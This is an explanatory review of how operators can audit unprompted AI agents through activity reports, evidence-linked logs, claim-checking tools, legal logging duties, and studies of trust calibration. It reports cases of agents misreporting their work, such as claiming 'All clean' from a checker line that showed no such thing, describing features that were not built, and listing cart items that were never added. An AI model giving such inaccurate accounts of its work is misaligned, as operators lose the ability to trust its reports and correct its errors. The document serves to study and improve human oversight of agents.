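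The reviewer still has to look at what the link leads to. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the line reporting 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." The line proved that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting mistake. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unchecked. The charity's agent might write "Test donation of £1 succeeded at 03:40 by card; other payment methods not tested."

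LEDGER builds such links automatically. It places the raw records in a bottom layer, groups them into units of work, and groups those into phases such as inspection and validation. Labelled links show, for example, that a command produced a file or that a test checked a change. A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the raw records.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and the first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points in a network, added a safeguard and wrote a new test for it. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing test run. LEDGER's graph linked each test to the behaviour it covered, so a reviewer could see how much of the agent's claim the tests supported.

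Ordinary software copies the raw records, but a language model decides how to group and connect them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They didn't test whether people find more errors with the graph than with a plain log. For the charity, the safest links are those that software makes when the action happens, such as the mail system's message number attached to the line "Sent 01:14".

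Collecting evidence doesn't have to slow an agent down. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) compared five policies for tying claims to stored sources, using the same model and the same tasks, which included conflicting sources and failed tools. The "evidence-aware" policy had the highest success rate, 73.1%, and also used the fewest calls and the least time. A policy designed to detect conflicts between sources was better at avoiding false acceptances, so an operator may have to choose between the fastest policy and the most cautious one.

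### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do the comparison automatically. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report, the records from before it, and guidance based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found. The model picks out the claims it can check and judges each one, citing its evidence. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the list loads more items only when the user presses a button.

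The researchers compared it with a baseline in which they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, after people had judged which claims were faithful.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims it flagged) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
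| Precision (share of its alarms that were correct) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

These percentages imply that FaithDetector missed 63 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. The baseline missed 195 and raised 78 false alarms. Since both used the same model, the improvement came from the procedure and the guidance.

An operator most needs to know how often the claims FaithDetector leaves unflagged are unfaithful. Of 1,893 unflagged claims, 63 (3.3%) were unfaithful, or one for every six or seven reports. If the charity's reports were similar, the manager would meet about one such claim a week. She could reasonably use the detector to decide where to look first, but she should still check for herself any claim where an error would have serious consequences.

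Some of the 42 false alarms arose because FaithDetector was stricter than the human judges. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a file. The records showed that the file had been absent before and that the installation had succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The judges accepted the claim because the file was a normal effect of the installation, while FaithDetector flagged it. The judges' standard seems sensible for a routine file, though most operators would prefer the stricter one for a payment.

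The test left out claims that the records couldn't confirm or refute, so the scores don't apply where a log has gaps. A program that checks the claims in a report will also miss any action the report leaves out. The researchers acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors, because the same team devised the guidance and labelled the test claims.

FaithDetector could check an overnight report before the manager arrives. But it has been tested only on material from prompted coding sessions, and nobody has measured how well it checks claims about donors or calendars.

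### Legal duties and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
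| 26 | Deployers, which use a system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

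An agent that only answers donors and edits a website would probably not count as high-risk. The charity would probably become a deployer under Article 26 if it operated in the EU and let the agent rank job applicants. The Act applies to high-risk systems whether or not someone requested each action.

Sato presents his declarations of intent as a way to comply with Article 12, though he says his document is not legal advice. Article 12 requires a record of events, not of an agent's reasons, so a provider could comply without such declarations. Halo-record is described more modestly on PyPI, as supplying evidence for an assessor without certifying anything.

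The IETF has not produced a common technical standard for these logs. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, filed on 22 May 2026, Kühlewind (2026) requested a preliminary session, a meeting that can lead to a working group on a new subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The published history includes no reason, so the decision may not reflect the idea's merits.

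Individual proposals keep appearing. The IETF's August draft, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), lists several others that sign or chain records of agents' actions, and states that neither technique is new. Sato's draft, which expires on 10 December 2026, is another. An operator choosing a product now can't rely on a shared format, but she can ask whether the supplier lets her export the log and whether someone other than the supplier can verify it.

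### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to check an agent's work also describes the people the agent dealt with. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of someone's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about that person. The charity's log could reveal who donates, who asked for a refund and which volunteer works at midnight.

Halo-record addresses this by storing hashes of a tool's inputs, along with a summary stripped of sensitive details. According to Help Net Security, it finds those details by matching common formats. This works for card numbers but can miss a sentence about Mrs Okafor's former husband, which has no fixed format. A hash made without a secret key can also identify someone, because anyone with the donor list can hash every address on it and look for a match.

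Hashing also makes the log less useful as evidence. The manager can use a hash to confirm that an email she still has is the one the agent read, but she can't recover the text of a deleted email from its hash. The charity could store the content separately and put only the hashes in the chain. If a donor asks it to erase her data, it can then delete the content without breaking the chain, whereas removing an entry would look like tampering. The remaining hash may still count as personal data, so the charity should take advice before relying on this approach.

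Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail people see and how many records they can open. The trustees might see monthly totals, and an outside IT contractor might see entries without names. The manager could open full entries, and an investigator could request particular entries by giving a reason.

How long to keep the records depends on when a problem might surface. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may need to outlast the agent, because harm can appear late or a new agent can continue the old one's work. But the longer the charity keeps private messages, the more a leak would expose. It can set different periods for different records. If it deleted everything after six months, it could lose the manager's approval of a standing permission while the agent was still acting on it. It should keep the record of a permission for as long as the permission lasts and for some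 time afterwards, and can delete the text of routine thank-you letters much sooner.

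## How can one tell whether an operator's trust is calibrated?

Logs and checks can show how reliable an agent has been, but someone also has to measure the operator's trust to find out whether it matches that reliability. Suppose the charity's manager rated her trust in the overnight agent at 4 out of 7 before it began sending reports, and at 6 three months later. The higher rating doesn't show that her trust is better calibrated, though the supplier might present it as a success. Even if the agent is known to get 90% of its work right, nobody can say whether it deserves a 4 or a 6, because no rule converts the scale into a success rate. If 4 was already about right and the agent hasn't improved, the reports have made her calibration worse.

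Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each of 16 reviews without help, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its correct advice but rejected less of its wrong advice. Higher trust therefore went with following the AI more in general, which is different from knowing when to follow it. The effects were small, and participants rated their trust only after the task.

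In another experiment, people identified sources of carbohydrates in food. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that trust correlated with accepting the AI's wrong predictions but not with accepting its correct ones. For participants' overall decisions, trust did not correlate significantly with reliance, whether the AI was right or wrong.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
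|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | "I can trust the agent": 6 out of 7 | How reliable the agent is |
| Stated confidence against correctness | She was 90% sure of each of 50 items, and 45 were right | Whether she can pick out the wrong items |
| Acceptance of right and wrong work | She accepted 88 of 90 right items and 9 of 10 wrong ones | Why she accepted them |
| Delegation behaviour | She lets the agent publish web pages without approval | Whether the pages are correct |

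People's reliance on an AI can change while their score on a trust questionnaire stays the same. Half of Schemmer and colleagues' participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. They were more likely than the other half to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct, but the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

Stated confidence can be compared directly with the agent's success rate because both use the same units. But if the agent is right 90% of the time, a manager who says "90%" about every item is perfectly calibrated, even though her answers won't help anyone find an error.

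*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement rates also count agreement with wrong advice, and that accuracy doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, whereas the charity's manager knows her donors.

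A person's trust can also match an agent's reliability by luck. A manager who accepts nine items in ten out of habit would keep doing so even if an update cut the agent's success rate to 60%. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from earlier research, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes too.

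### Finding 10 errors among 100 items

Signal detection theory is a way to analyse how well someone picks out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the agent's work. A hit is an incorrect item the manager rejects, and a miss is one she accepts. A false alarm is a correct item she rejects. Her sensitivity is how well she tells incorrect items from correct ones, and her threshold is how suspicious an item must look before she rejects it.

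Suppose the agent has finished 100 items, of which 10 are wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Without a report | With a report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items rejected (hits) | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong items accepted (misses) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Right items rejected (false alarms) | 10 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Right items accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 89% |

Accuracy rises because the manager makes 8 fewer false alarms and only 3 more misses. But accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare, because she could reach 90% accuracy by accepting everything without reading it.

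The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, and lower rates give negative numbers.

Without a report: *d′* = *z*(0.400) − *z*(0.111) = −0.25 − (−1.22) = 0.97

With a report: *d′* = *z*(0.100) − *z*(0.022) = −1.28 − (−2.01) = 0.73

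A *d′* of 0 would mean that she rejects right and wrong items at the same rate, and in this example the report has moved her closer to 0. A common measure of the threshold, −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2, rises from 0.74 to 1.65, so an item now has to look much worse before she rejects it. A report that describes every item as successfully completed could easily have this effect.

Ten errors are too few to support a firm conclusion about sensitivity. If she had caught 2 of the 10 with the report instead of 1, *d′* would have been 1.17, higher than without it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, makes extreme rates less extreme by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. With this correction, *d′* falls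 only from 0.97 to 0.82. A real test would need many more wrong items, from many nights.

The manager may also have different thresholds for different parts of the report. An item under "Failed" is like an alarm, and an item under "Done" is like an all-clear. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) links people's trust in a warning system to how far they adjust their threshold to its output. If the manager is equally suspicious of both lists, she is ignoring the report. If she never questions anything under "Done", she will accept every error the agent missed.

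### When errors have unequal costs

Suppose each false alarm wastes 5 minutes, and each error she misses costs 60 minutes more than one she catches. For 100 items, the totals are

Without a report: 6 × 60 + 10 × 5 = 410 minutes

With a report: 9 × 60 + 2 × 5 = 550 minutes

The charity loses 140 minutes by using the report, even though the report raised accuracy by five percentage points. The report would save time overall only if it shortened her review by more than 140 minutes. If a miss added only 10 minutes, the totals would be 110 minutes without a report and 100 with one, so the report would save 10 minutes.

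More generally, let *m* be the extra cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving aside any time saved on the review, the report does harm when

9*m* + 2*f* > 6*m* + 10*f*

which simplifies to *m* > 8*f* / 3. In this example, a miss has to cost more than about 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. A missed typing error in a calendar entry may not, but a missed grant deadline certainly does.

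*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows how to divide such a loss into two parts. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who relies on the AI equally often but chooses the best cases in which to do so, given the available information. Suppose, for simplicity, that this information is enough to identify every error. With the report, the manager rejects 3 items. An ideal reviewer who also rejected 3 would choose 3 that contain errors and miss the other 7, losing 420 minutes. So 420 of the 550 minutes are lost because the manager rejects too few items, and the other 130 because she chooses the wrong ones to reject.

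Without the report, she rejects 14 items. An ideal reviewer who rejected 14 would catch all 10 errors and waste 20 minutes on 4 correct items, so poor choices account for 390 of her 410 minutes. She therefore needs better evidence about which items are wrong when she works without the report, whereas when she has it she first needs a reason to reject more.

### Would she have made the same mistake alone?

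If the manager accepts a wrong item, the agent may have misled her, or she may already have believed the same thing. Suppose a donor accidentally paid twice and the agent recorded two gifts. The manager might have thought the payments were two gifts even if she had seen only the bank statement.

Schemmer and colleagues separate these cases by asking for a decision before people see the advice. They then calculate two shares:

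Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed to match correct advice / all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, so they seem to have mostly stuck with their first answer whatever the AI advised. Participants who saw the influential words switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time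 and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell them apart.

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach. Another ten used a simpler one that counts every accepted error as over-reliance, even if the person would have made it alone. The choice affects the results. Suppose the manager accepts 9 of 10 wrong items, but would have made the same mistake herself on 5 of them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) counts any agreement with a wrong AI, so her over-reliance is 9 out of 10. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. That leaves 5 items, of which she accepted 4, so her over-reliance is 4 out of 5.

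This kind of measurement is difficult with an overnight agent, because the agent acts before the manager can form a view. Each week, the charity could show her a few of the original emails and ask what she would have done, then reveal what the agent did. Schemmer and colleagues warn that deciding first changes the task and may itself reduce over-reliance, so she would probably be more careful with these emails than she is on an ordinary morning.

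She also can't count the errors she missed by looking at the items she rejected. When she uses the report, 9 of the 10 errors are among the 97 items she accepted, so someone has to recheck a random sample of those against the original records.

### The agent, the task type and the item

A manager can be calibrated to the agent in general, to a type of task or to a single item. Suppose the 100 items divide like this:

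| Task type | Items | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor replies | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Calendar changes | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Website edits | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

If she expects 90% of everything to be right, her trust matches the agent's overall accuracy, but it is too low for donor replies and far too high for website edits. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Even if she knows that 65% of website edits are right, she doesn't know which 7 of the 20 are wrong.

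A daily report could plausibly help operators most in judging how far to trust the agent on each type of task, because it can show results for each type side by side, provided that they come from checks outside the agent. For trust in the agent in general, a monthly figure would do just as well. One night provides too few results to judge a task type. Even with 20 edits, 13 of them right, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the report should give a running total for each type and start a new one when the model changes.

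*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users this kind of information before they delegate. Gu sorted requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, into 30 task types and calculated how often each model won in each type. Knowing the task type helped predict the winner. But a model can win most of its comparisons and still often be wrong, and Gu did not test whether showing users this information improves their trust. The charity would learn more from its own agent's checked results.

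A report helps an operator judge a single item only if it includes checks that could have failed, such as the test donation in the specimen report. *Are You Really Sure?* notes that in many studies people's trust or reliance became better calibrated but their final performance did not improve, and a lack of such evidence may be one reason.

### What people say and what they hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do. Each person rated nine scenarios from a set of 45. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. After controlling for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation.

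These answers suggest that people delegate selectively and that trust guides their choices. But respondents gave both ratings in the same survey, about an agent they had only imagined, so general enthusiasm for AI could have raised both. Wheeler and colleagues caution that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 73 students did as they carried out 16 tasks on a test website. Fifty of them could give the work to an AI assistant. If people delegate according to risk, they should use the assistant less for deleting records than for reading them. The students sent it an average of 0.386 messages per deletion task and 0.391 per reading task, and differences between the four kinds of operation weren't statistically significant. About half of the variation in use was between individuals,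 and an instruction to rely on the assistant as much as possible raised use only modestly.

In the survey, people said their willingness to delegate depended heavily on the task, but the students' behaviour depended more on the person. Because the two studies involved different people and tasks, they don't directly measure the gap between what people say and what they do. The students' tasks were all on one website, where a wrong deletion did them little harm, while the survey covered tasks from booking travel to emotional support. Dizon and colleagues also didn't measure trust, and they note that one can't tell from a count of messages whether people were more careful with risky tasks. A direct test would ask people what they would delegate and then record what the same people handed over.

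Counting messages would miss most delegation to an unprompted agent, since one "always yes" can cover hundreds of later actions. The charity could instead record which permissions the manager grants and withdraws, and which entries she opens before accepting them. She may sincerely say she would never let the agent publish a web page without her approval, and then find that she gave it an "always yes" for web pages in June.

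## Do reports and audit trails improve trust calibration?

The charity's manager hopes a morning report will help her tell the agent's good work from its bad. In the experiment closest to her situation, a better display of an agent's work seemed to help people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more errors, and it left them more confident about the ones they missed. The experiments on this question tested related things, such as a record of the agent's steps, a plan or an explanation, rather than daily reports from unprompted agents. Most were done in a single session and on work that somebody had requested.

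### Twelve people checking a web agent

The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. As it works, the agent gives the user a trace of its progress, made up of planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

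In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave the agent and come back to it. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. Even so, the participant and agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

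The second study took away the controls and kept only the review. Participants imagined that they had set a task and come back after the agent had finished, which is the manager's position at nine o'clock. They had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three summaries with the full trace beside it:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
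- A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

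The specification led to the most correct judgements, 15 out of 23 (65%), but took longest. The worst summary led to 9 (39%), a difference of six judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

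| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence when participants missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |

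Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, corrected for small samples. For confidence in missed errors, the difference is 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34 points, so the ratio is 0.88. The correction reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The published averages also show that the small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They rejected two when they used the ordinary trace and none when they used the new interface. They caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 out of 24.

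The confidence ratings are more worrying for calibration. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.05 on average when the answer was right and 3.64 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A user who rechecked the answers she felt unsure about would often have gone back to the wrong ones with the ordinary trace, but with the new interface her doubts would no longer have helped her find them.

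### What a sample of twelve can support

Most of the intervals in the table include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero. It is based on 11 judgements per interface, and the calculation treats these as independent even though some participants must have made more than one. Among several intervals, one may also exclude zero by chance.

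The study could easily have missed a useful improvement. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the researchers would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the share of errors found rose from 54% to nearly 90%. An increase to 65% would be well worth having, but a study this small would probably not detect it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low power and therefore report effect sizes and intervals.

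The set-up may also have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have given them the same answer whichever interface they had. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

The new interface also relied on the agent's own account. Although the researchers wrote its annotations by hand, it showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks added to people's confidence. The experiment therefore tested a better-organised self-report, and ticks from an independent check, such as the test donation in the charity's report, might have a different effect.

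### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others cited the mere presence of evidence. Such explanations were most common where the display emphasised the process. Participants found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most.

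A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct result because an agent can choose the right steps but carry one out badly. A flowchart of how the charity's agent sent the Hartwell Trust's report would look faultless, even though the Trust never received it.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. The accounting check on the charity's report carries the same risk. A manager who finds that the totals agree may feel she has reviewed the night's work.

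Reports should still show the agent's process, because people also used it to find errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, although the task required it. People with the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary, and some felt lost without the order of events.

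Participants most valued information about what the agent had assumed or failed to find, and two of them used the listed assumptions to discover errors. Such a list is also easy to add to an activity report. An entry like "Assumed that the price list from March still applies" takes one line, and a manager may see immediately that the assumption is wrong.

### Plans and explanations

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested whether it helps users to see an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. Their 248 participants used agents as everyday assistants. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the experiment found that involving users in the planning doesn't support appropriate trust. Pochampally, An and Chen draw a related lesson from it in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), that people easily misjudge an agent whose plan looks plausible but contains a subtle error.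 The result fits the comments about logical steps and comes from a much larger sample. The manager couldn't review plans overnight anyway, since she is asleep when the agent makes them.

Older research on military vehicles is more favorable to explanations. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments run for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, and a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes when something might lie ahead. Some of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers gave each participant one of three levels of access to RoboLeader's reasoning and counted how often participants at each level accepted a wrong suggestion.

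In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency, meaning uncritical acceptance of the agent's suggestions. But when the agent added further information that left the situation ambiguous, people became more complacent again, performed worse and had poorer trust calibration.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. This may mean that an agent's reasons are most useful to operators who have little other information. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information of their own may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations.

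The charity manager's situation is closer to the first experiment, because at nine o'clock she knows little about the night beyond what the agent reports. A short reason for each unusual action could help her, but a detail she can't interpret, such as "confidence 0.7" with no explanation of what the number predicts, could make her less careful. The comparison is loose because RoboLeader's supervisors decided on each route before the convoy took it, whereas she reads about actions already taken.

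### Learning from results

All these studies examined what people notice in a display. A daily report might work differently, by helping the operator learn over weeks where the agent goes wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this.

The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's initial solutions was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

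They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Just over 90% of attempts in both rounds included some check beyond the required one, but in the second round their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and a refund of the same amount would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Across all the silent defects, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in 35 of 71 cases, but in 5 of those 35 they looked at the evidence and missed the problem.

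Participants' confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 for defects they had fixed and 3.94 for those they had missed, a difference too small to be much of a warning that a defect remained. Seeing their results seems to have improved participants' reviewing but not their ability to judge how well they had reviewed.

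Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. High ratings didn't identify the more careful people, because everyone used the scale differently. But a manager who feels she checked less carefully than usual today probably did, and could set a few items aside to review in the afternoon.

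The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. The feedback showed true outcomes, not the agent's account of its work. A manager might learn something similar from a weekly list of items that later turned out to be wrong, but not from a daily line that reads "31 done".

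Visible failures also made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds, one alarming entry in a report won't keep a manager watchful for long.

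### Actions that a report describes too late

Operators want some things from an agent that no report can provide. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they would have wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
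|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out, although a mistake in the assignment check would have had worse consequences for a student. All 20 students identified the missing confirmation step as the risk, including one who acknowledged having told the agent to send the message. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when people accept that the agent did the job competently but still wish it had not acted without their approval. They suggest that people feel this regret when an action is irreversible and visible to others.

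The students' trust varied from task to task, which Pochampally and colleagues describe as calibration. In Lee and See's sense, trust is calibrated only if it follows the agent's actual reliability, which the study did not measure independently. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, so its quality may have affected their trust. The task order, which was the same for everyone, and the lack of an email preview in this version of OpenClaw may also have affected it.

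When an overnight agent's report includes the entry "Sent 01:14, cannot be undone", the manager learns of the action too late to decide whether it should happen. Keeping that decision would require a permission rule set beforehand. A report can help with a milder complaint from the same study. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file in their folder, and one objected that it hadn't mentioned it. Pochampally and colleagues propose a running log of such side effects, but they didn't test one.

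What an agent may do alone could matter more than how well people review its work afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that the strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. If the same holds for the charity, a tighter rule about which emails the agent may send would prevent more trouble than a better description of the emails it sent.

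Watching the agent live isn't a perfect alternative either, because the screen, unlike a report, can change before the operator has read it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, eight participants described switching their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

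### Information or reassurance?

The argument for reporting is that operators learn from feedback and discover problems earlier, and that an agent (or its supplier) may behave better when someone keeps a record.

Earlier discovery of errors is the easiest benefit to defend because it doesn't require better judgement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily recognised faulty code when a failed check pointed to it. But this benefit covers only errors that something has already flagged. The manager has to find the rest herself, and the new interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study didn't help people catch more of them.

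There is promising evidence that people learn to calibrate their trust, but this learning hasn't been separated from the effects of practice, and it depends on feedback about true results. Gu, who proposed showing users how well a model does on each type of task, warns that a high score may itself lead people to rely on the model too much, and would display the model's limitations alongside the score.

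The idea that logs deter poor work remains a guess. A human clerk who knows that the manager reads the log may take more care. In the second and third web-agent studies, the agent had finished before the participants arrived, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects, so none of these studies could have detected a change in the agent's behaviour. Deterring the supplier may be more realistic, because a supplier who knows that customers can inspect the log has a commercial reason to fix the problems it reveals.

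The opposing view is that reports mainly make people feel better about delegating. Buell and Norton found in 2011 that people value a service more when they are shown the effort behind it. A list of 31 completed items shows effort, but it would be just as long if several were wrong. The web-agent experiment fits this view, because participants found the same number of errors but were more confident when they missed them. A programmer also told Dissanayake and colleagues, about two checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The programmer had taken an active part in the checking but still treated a pass as proof of more than it covered.

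The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of content. An entry informs the manager if it would have read differently had the work gone wrong. "Test donation failed at 03:24" meets that standard, as does "Test donation succeeded" if software ran the test. "Published the donation page" would appear in the report whether or not the payment form worked, so it can only reassure her. On present evidence, an operator can expect a report to help her respond faster to flagged problems, but her growing comfort with the agent doesn't show that she is judging it better.

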